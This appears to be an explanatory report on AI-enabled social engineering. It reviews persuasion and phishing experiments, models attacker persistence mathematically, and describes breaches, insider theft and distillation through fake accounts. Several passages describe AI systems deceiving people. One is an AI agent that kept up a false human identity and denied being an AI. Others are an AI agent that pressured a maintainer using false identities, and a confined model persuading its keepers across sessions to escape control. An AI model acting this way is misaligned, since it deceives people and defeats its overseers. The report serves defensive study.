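Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their control group read cards that favoured one side, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to one-sided information. Talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition in the public policy tests, and more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen investment in the finance tests. On health, the researchers found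 no effect on either action they measured. Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A success rate from one country and subject is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of these experiments took place in an AI company.

### AI-written phishing

Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to get the recipient to reveal a secret or take an action. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited mainly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing and did not know that the researchers were counting clicks. Of those sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human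 help.

Each group had about 25 members, so roughly three people clicked in the group sent ordinary emails and thirteen or fourteen in each of the other groups. The gap between ordinary and AI-written phishing is large enough to take seriously even with so few people. The tie between AI and experts is much less certain, because with groups this small the true click rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction.

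The tie also came from an unequal comparison. The AI system searched for public information about each target and wrote a separate email for each, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. The experiment most clearly shows that automation makes it inexpensive to give each target individual attention. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. This matters more to an attacker who would be satisfied with any of several hundred employees than to a spy who wants one particular engineer and can afford to pay a person to study them.

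Two studies collected people's judgements of AI-written phishing instead of counting clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that readers with moderate knowledge of phishing found AI-written examples realistic and not very suspicious. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people would do with a full inbox, so trials that send simulated phishing to a company's own staff are more informative about workplaces.

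### Trust built over a week

Some fraudsters spend weeks becoming a victim's friend before they ask for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do this. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent with an invented life story, but participants believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

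Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app that the AI recommended and about four (18%) installed the one that the human recommended. Participants also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires. Some had asked their partner whether it was an AI and believed the denial. One found the AI's company "almost addictive".

The comparison with human fraudsters is weak. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their ordinary duties. The AI restarted conversations that had gone quiet, and participants sent it 70 to 80% of their messages, so it may have succeeded more through attentiveness than skill. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have wanted more. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The study is more convincing evidence that an AI can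 keep up a false identity for a week and then get a favour from someone who trusts it.

Participants gave up nothing by doing the favour. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations. The experiment tested relationship-building, which these insiders said low-level workers do before senior specialists take over to get the victim's money.

### Getting an employee to break a rule

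*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an attack on a gatekeeper. The researchers built an AI system that makes voice calls and recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each person received three calls. Two of the calls were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All of this information was fictitious.

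The researchers gave four groups of 60 people each increasingly strong warnings. In the group told only that a secretary should be professional, 46 people (77%) gave away the secret. In the group with the strongest warning, which described earlier telephone attacks on the company and each employee's duty to protect its information, 20 people (33%) did. Of the 116 people across all groups who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for the request by email.

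A clear warning cut disclosure by more than half. The remaining disclosure rate of one third does not predict what real employees would do. Unlike the participants, a real secretary has a job to lose, colleagues to protect and experience of the company's procedures, and would probably be more careful as a result. But the participants were expecting calls and had just watched a video about their task, while a real secretary might be in the middle of something else. The study had no human callers, so it cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than a practised fraudster would have.

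In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described a UK AI Security Institute study in which about 16,000 people played games of deception and were rewarded for withholding information from an AI partner. Gausen reported that AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets, but did not say by how much. The AI-box games more closely resemble the situation of a gatekeeper with firm orders to refuse, but they were not controlled experiments.

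These results don't show how often an AI could get a trained engineer to break a rule they understood when they might lose their job if caught. This would be hard to test ethically, because participants would have to believe their jobs were at risk. The results do show that people readily do small favours for an AI that gives a plausible reason, and an engineer may see a routine approval as a small favour too.

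### What raises persuasiveness, and what adds little

How developers train a model affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. In the 2025 opinion experiments, using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small, freely downloadable model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. An outsider with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive system that isn't subject to a large developer's safeguards.

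The number of factual claims was the best predictor of a change of opinion. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

AI can produce claims much faster than people can. In the comparison with human experts, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

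The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. But the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent its facts did not make it more persuasive.

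Personal information had a small effect in political arguments, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than one, whether the researchers put it in the model's instructions or used it in training. It seems to matter more in phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* compared four levels of personalisation, and the highest was 7.6 points more convincing than the lowest on a 100-point scale. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, readers found emails less suspicious when they rated them as more personal or the sender as more credible. This is probably because personal details do little to improve an argument about housing policy, but mentioning the reader's current project can make a stranger seem like a colleague.

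Conversation is clearly more persuasive than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI changed opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word text by the same model. There is less evidence about longer contact. The romance-scam study had no comparison group with a shorter relationship. Gausen also described a month-long study of 3,500 people, who sought an AI's company more over time even though they enjoyed it less. The talk did not include results on whether they did what the AI asked. In the telephone study, longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed. People may have noticed the deception as the call went on, or those who were already suspicious may have kept the caller talking.

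Akbulut and colleagues counted how often models used eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Models that used them more often did not consistently persuade more people. A gatekeeper who watches only for pressure and emotional appeals could miss an effective message that is friendly and full of facts.

### Whether models agree to attempt harmful persuasion

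A model's persuasive ability is less dangerous if the model refuses to use it for harm. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models try to persuade, rather than whether they succeed. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a user of a statement, a second model plays the user, and a third judges from the messages whether the first is trying to persuade. Because the user is simulated, the test can include terrorism and other serious crimes without exposing anyone to the arguments. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions about cake to kidnapping for ransom. One category covers undermining human control, with statements such as "You should grant me root access to the system", meaning unrestricted control of a computer.

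*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a summary by the same team, reports the August 2025 results. Many leading models complied with requests to persuade, even on plainly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30% of those cases. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40% of the time, depending on the kind of harm, and almost never refused after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

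The team repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). Compliance with requests to persuade people on plainly harmful topics fell to near zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of these requests, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on the reasoning setting the user chose, and was about 90% on low and 25% on high. A developer can evidently train a model to refuse such requests, but a newer version is not always safer.

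The improvement was much smaller in the category closest to an attack on a gatekeeper. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time, up from about zero in earlier versions. This may be partly because requests for access often look innocent. IT staff ask for root access every day, and a model cannot easily tell from the request alone whether granting it would do harm.

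In this test the model follows an instruction to persuade, as it would for a human attacker. A model trying to escape a sandbox would have to use persuasion without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues came a little closer to that situation in one condition, where they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, did not tell it to manipulate anyone, and instructed it not to deceive. In the public-policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained at least one of the eight manipulative techniques, compared with 30.3% when the researchers told it to use them.

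## Why persistence matters

Persuasion experiments usually give each participant a single message or conversation. A real attacker whose first request fails can send another or write to the target's colleague, so an organisation can be at risk even when nearly every attempt fails. The danger depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and what happens when somebody notices one.

### The chance of at least one success

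Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The attacker therefore has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and the chance passes 50% at the 139th. Halving the success rate to 0.25% only doubles the number of attempts needed to reach 78%, from 300 to 600.

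An AI agent that asks its supervisors for only ten approvals a day makes 300 requests in a month. Email gives outsiders far more opportunities. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the roughly 23,000 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, receive about 30 million emails a month, and a security filter blocks half of them. HealthTech calculated that roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through each month even if the defences worked 99.9% of the time. Those emails would come from many unrelated senders, but a single patient attacker could easily hide among them.

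### When somebody reports an attempt

The first formula assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to the attacker's exposure with probability d, and otherwise has no effect, and that exposure ends the campaign. The attacker succeeds at the first attempt with probability p, at the second with probability (1 − p − d) × p, at the third with probability (1 − p − d)² × p, and so on. The sum of this series is the chance of eventual success:

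p / (p + d)

The campaign must end in either success or exposure, and the formula gives the chance that it ends in success. If p is 0.5% and d is 10%, that chance is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%, however long the attacker persists. The table shows how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts when p is 0.5%.

| Chance of exposure per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | No limit |
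|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Detection has little effect over ten attempts, but over 300 it largely determines the outcome. The final result depends only on the ratio of the detection rate, d, to the attacker's success rate, p, so doubling d helps an organisation as much as halving p. Either change reduces the 5% to 2.4%. Without detection, greater resistance only delays the attacker's success, unless it reduces p to zero.

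These benefits depend on what the organisation does with a report. If an outsider can return under a new name after each exposure without being recognised, each return is a new campaign with its own 5% chance of success. Fifteen campaigns give the attacker slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. The timing of attempts matters too, because the second formula applies only when they come one after another. An attacker who sends 300 messages at once has made every attempt before anyone can report the first, so the chance of at least one success goes back up to 78%. A quick response can then only limit the damage, for example by cancelling a password that somebody has just given away.

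### Rates from workplace trials

The values of p and d in these examples are illustrative. Researchers have estimated real values by sending simulated phishing emails to people at work. These trials mostly count clicks on a link, and people click links more readily than they approve sensitive requests.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a simulated phishing trial on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees knew that their employer ran such exercises but not when. The organisation used ten different emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023. The least effective, about an Outlook password, got 1.8% of recipients to click, and the most effective, about vacation policy, got 30.8%. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

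Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), of ETH Zurich, report in *Phishing in Organizations* that a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, in response to 4.1%. By the end, 32% of employees had clicked at least once.

If every click were independent, the first formula would predict that about 37% of the company's employees and about 65% of the hospital system's would click at least once. Both predictions are somewhat too high, as one would expect if some people click repeatedly and others hardly ever do.

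The company also gave its employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it on 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails. About a tenth of these reports came within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing email reached 100 employees at once, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department only about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

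Reporting was less common at the American university that Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. Between 2016 and 2020, the university sent 192,840 simulated emails to 19,341 staff, who clicked on 12.5% and reported 5.6%. If a click counts as success and a report as exposure, the second formula gives an attacker who sends one email at a time a 69% chance of getting a click before a report. At the company the ETH team studied, the chance is 38%. These figures are rough because some people both click and report, and because a click alone is rarely enough for an attacker. But they do show that an organisation with an active reporting system can still be more likely to get a click before a report.

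### What training achieves

Organisations usually try to lower p by training their staff, often with a page of advice shown to anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of this training or to a control group that saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, a relative reduction of 9.5%. If training reduced a success rate of 0.5% by the same proportion, 300 attempts would still have a 74% chance of at least one success, compared with 78% without training. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

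The effect is small partly because people don't read the advice. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a plain page of advice did not improve.

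The ETH studies are also discouraging about the advice itself. In the 15-month trial, 801 employees in the half that received training clicked at least twice, compared with 647 in the half that did not. Some may have misunderstood the training page. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing the page, 43% said it made them feel safe.

The second ETH trial compared the effect of training content with that of a reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees. After a failure, some employees saw a training page, some received only an email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training, and some heard nothing. Among people who failed at least once, ten of the 127 who heard nothing failed all three tests, compared with one of the 151 who saw the training page and two of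 the 136 who received only the warning. These numbers are very small, but there were more cases to compare on clicks, and there the people who received only the warning did better than those who saw the training page. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice made no significant difference.

Warnings on emails worked much better than training. In the 15-month trial, the third of employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the groups that saw a short or a detailed warning clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. The real benefit may be smaller, because the company put warnings only on simulated phishing, and employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. Still, people see a warning while they are deciding, whereas training depends on what they remember weeks later. For an engineer approving an AI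 system's requests, the equivalent might be a notice on the approval screen that the request comes from a system under test.

### Where the simple formulas go wrong

Both formulas use a single success rate for every attempt, but people differ widely. At the American university, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues estimated that the earlier click itself raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and that most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people.

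The effect of these differences depends on whom the attacker can approach. Suppose that 90 of 100 employees never give in and the other ten give in to 5% of attempts, so the average is still 0.5%. An attacker who makes all 300 attempts on one person chosen at random has about a 10% chance of success, because that person will probably be one of the 90. Three attempts on each of the 100 employees give a 79% chance. If the attacker knows who the ten are and spreads the 300 attempts among them, success is almost certain. The first formula can therefore greatly overestimate the danger to a single gatekeeper and underestimate the danger from an attacker who can find the weakest gatekeeper.

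Reporting varies even more from person to person than clicking does. University staff who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. An attacker who identified and avoided the regular reporters would be much less likely to be exposed than the organisation's average reporting rate suggests.

On the whole, the university's staff did not learn from their mistakes in a way that would make p fall over time. After clicking on an email and seeing the page of advice, they were somewhat more likely to click on the next one, especially when it used a similar approach. Some pages largely removed this effect, including those that explained how to report an email. People also did not seem to tire of the exercises. In the 15-month trial they reported emails at a steady rate, and at UC San Diego Health they were about as likely to complete a repeated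 training session as a first one.

But employees in those two trials received at most about one simulated email a month, and more intense pressure can wear people down. In prompt bombing, an attacker repeatedly sends login requests to an employee's phone until the employee approves one. According to DomainTools, a security company, this featured in 14% of the social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Each request is the same, so if later ones succeed more often, it is because the earlier ones wore the employee down.

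Attackers also adapt by trying several stories and keeping the one that works. The best phishing email at UC San Diego Health was 17 times as effective as the worst, so attackers gain far more this way than they lose to training.

Attempts can also all fail for the same reason, which helps the defender. If no employee can open a particular network connection alone, the 300th request to one person will fail just as the first did. The first formula applies only where each attempt has some chance of success.

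### People in real breaches

Simulated emails do not show how often attackers eventually succeed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and finds human involvement in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier. Verizon says the incidents took place in the twelve months to October 2025.

Social engineering accounts for only part of the 62%. In the 2025 edition, human involvement also included the use of stolen passwords and mistakes. In the 2026 edition, social engineering was the main pattern in 16% of breaches. Attackers first got in through phishing in 16% of cases, and in another 6% through pretexting, which means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by telephone. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, and had overtaken stolen passwords.

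These figures count only breaches, so they don't show how often attempts succeed. Verizon noted that they also predate the newest AI models. Phishing accounted for the same share of breaches as a year earlier, despite the training that many organisations require. Verizon also found that people are easier to deceive by voice or text message than by email, with a median success rate 40% higher in simulated attacks.

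### XZ Utils: pressure on one maintainer

Most phishing targets many people and relies on any one of them making a quick mistake. In the XZ Utils case, someone spent more than two years winning the trust of one volunteer, Lasse Collin. He maintained XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression programs included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages and records of code changes.

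In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In April 2022, a person calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four contributions. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in a month later. The timeline lists seven messages from the two of them in two months. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work.

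Jia Tan was the obvious person for Collin to share control with, and by the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. According to the timeline, Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet.

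In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the project's test files and published a new version. On several widely used Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. It worked through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Jia Tan and another set of unknown accounts then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version quickly.

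Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, while looking into something else. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed SSH logins using a lot of computing power and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Few distributors had adopted the affected versions by then, and most of those had included them only in pre-release systems. Fortune (2024) reported about two weeks later that nobody knew who Jia Tan was, and judged that the operation was probably state-backed.

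The first formula would have been a poor guide to this campaign. The attacker made only a few requests, but each one added to the pressure, and Jia Tan's useful work made agreeing seem more reasonable. The messages also carried almost no risk of exposing the attacker, because impatient users are common in volunteer software projects. The attack failed because its code had faults, and better-written code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

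Publicity then made the same approach easier to recognise. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) warned maintainers that XZ Utils might not be an isolated case. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, had received a suspicious series of emails and stopped what looked like a similar takeover. Axios' *Open-source developers face a potential social-engineering crisis* (2024) reported that three JavaScript projects were targeted. Exposing one campaign can also raise the chance of exposing the next, even if it targets different people, and the second formula leaves out this benefit of reporting.

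### What an AI system adds

AI makes each attempt cheaper, as the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues suggested, so attacks that succeed too rarely to interest a human fraudster may still be worthwhile. Verizon found that the median attacker had researched or used AI assistance for 15 documented techniques, although nearly all the AI-assisted malware relied on well-known methods.

AI also makes it easier to maintain several identities at once. Whoever was behind Jia Tan had to write as a patient contributor, an irritated user and a sympathetic one, and keep them consistent in public. An AI system could do this against hundreds of maintainers or employees at the same time. It could make many attempts before anyone reported the first, and have several invented people appear to agree with one another. The AI agent that pressed a software maintainer in July 2026 used false identities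 in much the same way.

The third advantage is memory. An AI system that keeps a record of every contact can return to the people who nearly agreed, avoid those who report it, and change a story that has failed. In the university data, earlier clicks and reports predicted later ones well, which suggests that such a record could be useful. A human team can keep the same records, but it needs time to read them before each message.

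A confined AI system has fewer of these advantages than an outsider using AI. It may have only one channel and a handful of keepers, all of whom know which system is writing to them, so it can't easily start again under a new name. Its operators can record everything it writes, may be able to clear its memory between sessions, and can end its attempts by stopping it once it is exposed. But the people who decide whether to stop it often want its work to continue, and they may treat a suspicious request as a fault in one session, correct it and start the next. The system can then try another campaign, with the same chance of success as before if the correction hasn't changed its behaviour. To prevent this, the developer has to count suspicious requests across all sessions and copies of the model, and decide in advance how many will end the model's access.

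## How outsiders reach restricted models through staff and suppliers

An outsider who wants to use or copy a restricted AI model can approach anyone who already has some access, including the developer's employees, suppliers and customers, and volunteers whose software the developer uses. Several of the best-documented cases since 2024 began outside the developer, and in some of them the outsiders did not need to persuade anyone.

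### Deceived employees and maintainers

In 2024, a group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter and believes is based in China sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file supposedly describing the problem. Opening it would have installed malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source and disclosed it that October, saying that its filters had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. The attackers are not known to have obtained anything.

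A deception in March 2026 was more successful, although the victim did not work for an AI company. Jason Saayman maintains Axios, a free JavaScript library (unrelated to the news outlet) that programs use to send requests over the internet. Attackers posing as a company's founder invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where Saayman saw a message that some software on the computer was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers control of the computer, which they used to publish two malicious versions of Axios. Google's security researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

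The poisoned versions were available for about three hours, and in that time an automated process that prepares OpenAI's Mac applications for release downloaded and ran one of them. The process had access to the certificate that shows the applications are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. It traced its own part in the incident to a mistaken setting that let the process use a new release before anyone had time to check it. As in the XZ Utils case, the attackers had to deceive only one maintainer to put hostile code into software that many organisations use.

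### Claude Mythos Preview and the Mercor breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to about 50 organisations, which were to use it for defence under Project Glasswing. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks. Citing documents and one unnamed person, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that its members used a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased AI models.

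One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly used the access that came with this job. It still had to find the model, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from another supplier, Mercor.

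Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that a different group, Lapsus$, then deliberately targeted Mercor and used the compromised library to get in.

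The only figures for the size of the theft come from the thieves. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a security information service, relays Lapsus$'s claim to have taken about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that, among Mercor's customers, Meta suspended its work with the company, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Mercor confirmed the breach about a week before the Mythos announcement, so Anthropic had some warning that outsiders might hold information about its projects. It may not have known that this included the pattern of its web addresses.

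The group used Mythos regularly for at least two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. They said they acted out of curiosity. According to Tom's Hardware, they gave the model simple tasks such as building websites and avoided cybersecurity work so that Anthropic would not notice. Monitoring that looks for dangerous requests can miss an intruder who makes only harmless ones.

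Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings, so the public account of how the group got in comes mainly from Bloomberg's source.

The reported facts do not show social engineering, although Tom's Hardware brings it up when discussing the case. The reports do not describe anyone tricking or persuading an employee of Anthropic or the contractor into granting access. They describe a person misusing legitimate access and the group guessing a web address. Guessing the address should not have been enough to get in, because a web address is not a password. If the reports are right, the vendor's environment probably checked that a user had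 a valid login but not whether that user was allowed to use this particular model.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 3,000 people independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but the case provides no evidence of that. The Discord group had a contractor among its members, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service may not have had.

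An earlier, less serious case did involve social engineering of a supplier's staff. In November 2025, Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with web analytics software, detected a text-message phishing campaign against its employees. An attacker exported data about some users of OpenAI's programming interface, including names, email addresses and approximate locations, but did not get passwords, conversations or access to a model. A list of OpenAI's business customers is useful for writing convincing phishing emails, and OpenAI warned those customers to expect some and stopped using Mixpanel.

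### Jobs under false names

An outsider can also apply for a job. Since at least 2024, US authorities have described a large North Korean operation in which remote IT workers use stolen or invented identities to get jobs at Western companies, mainly to earn money for the state. Accomplices in the US receive the company's laptop and keep it connected, so the employee seems to be working from an American home.

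In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells training against social engineering, disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, which found no problem because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. When the new laptop arrived, the worker began loading malicious software onto it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert, and staff cut the laptop off within about half an hour, before the worker had obtained anything.

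In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges over a scheme in which people used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. One of these companies was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In early 2024, someone overseas used a company laptop to access the contractor's files, including technical data under military export controls.

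Neither employer develops leading AI models. In the filing for its stock market flotation in October 2026, Anthropic listed the risks that it might hire someone under a false identity and that employees might be pressured to share sensitive data. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* presents both as possibilities, and companies list many dangers in such filings that have never occurred. Still, AI developers also hire remote engineers, and their products make the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers who seemed unable to write code or professional English unaided were using Claude to hold engineering jobs at large companies.

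### Insiders who help an outsider

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is the clearest example of an insider prosecuted for stealing from a leading AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips, software and data centres that Google uses to train AI models. He pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google's monitoring from detecting the copying. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

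Nobody seems to have persuaded Ding to start the theft. According to the indictment, a Chinese start-up offered him a post as chief technology officer in June 2022, about three weeks after the copying began, and he later founded his own company. The offer may have encouraged him to continue.

Ding manipulated other people at Google. He had a colleague scan his badge at the office entrance while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague probably thought of this as a small favour. When Google detected a further upload in December 2023, Ding told its investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. The investigator had already caught him doing something forbidden, but his plausible story still gave him several more weeks. Google discovered the earlier uploads later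 that month, after learning that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

Clear cases of outsiders paying insiders come from outside the AI industry. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy customers' details. Coinbase had dismissed workers in previous months for looking at records without a business reason, but it recognised these incidents as one campaign only when the criminals demanded $20 million. Support staff often work for contractors and earn far less than the engineers whose systems they can see, and AI companies use contractors in much the same way.

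### False customers

The largest documented effort to get around access restrictions at AI companies uses their sign-up pages. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies legitimately distill their own models, but distillation also lets a competitor imitate a model without getting its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

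The activity continued after it was publicly exposed. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* summarises Bloomberg's coverage of new findings that Anthropic published in September 2026. Between May and July, Moonshot alone had more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, well above the February total for all three companies. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, because Anthropic does not allow access from China. Moonshot also forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as its own and used the exchanges for training.

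Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that the operators behind such accounts buy stolen card details and hijacked accounts on the dark web. They give themselves away when an account sends thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, or when many new accounts appear at once. An operator can make one of these signs less obvious only by making the other more obvious. The February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. If all of Moonshot's later traffic went through its 5,380 accounts, each handled about 4,300 exchanges on average.

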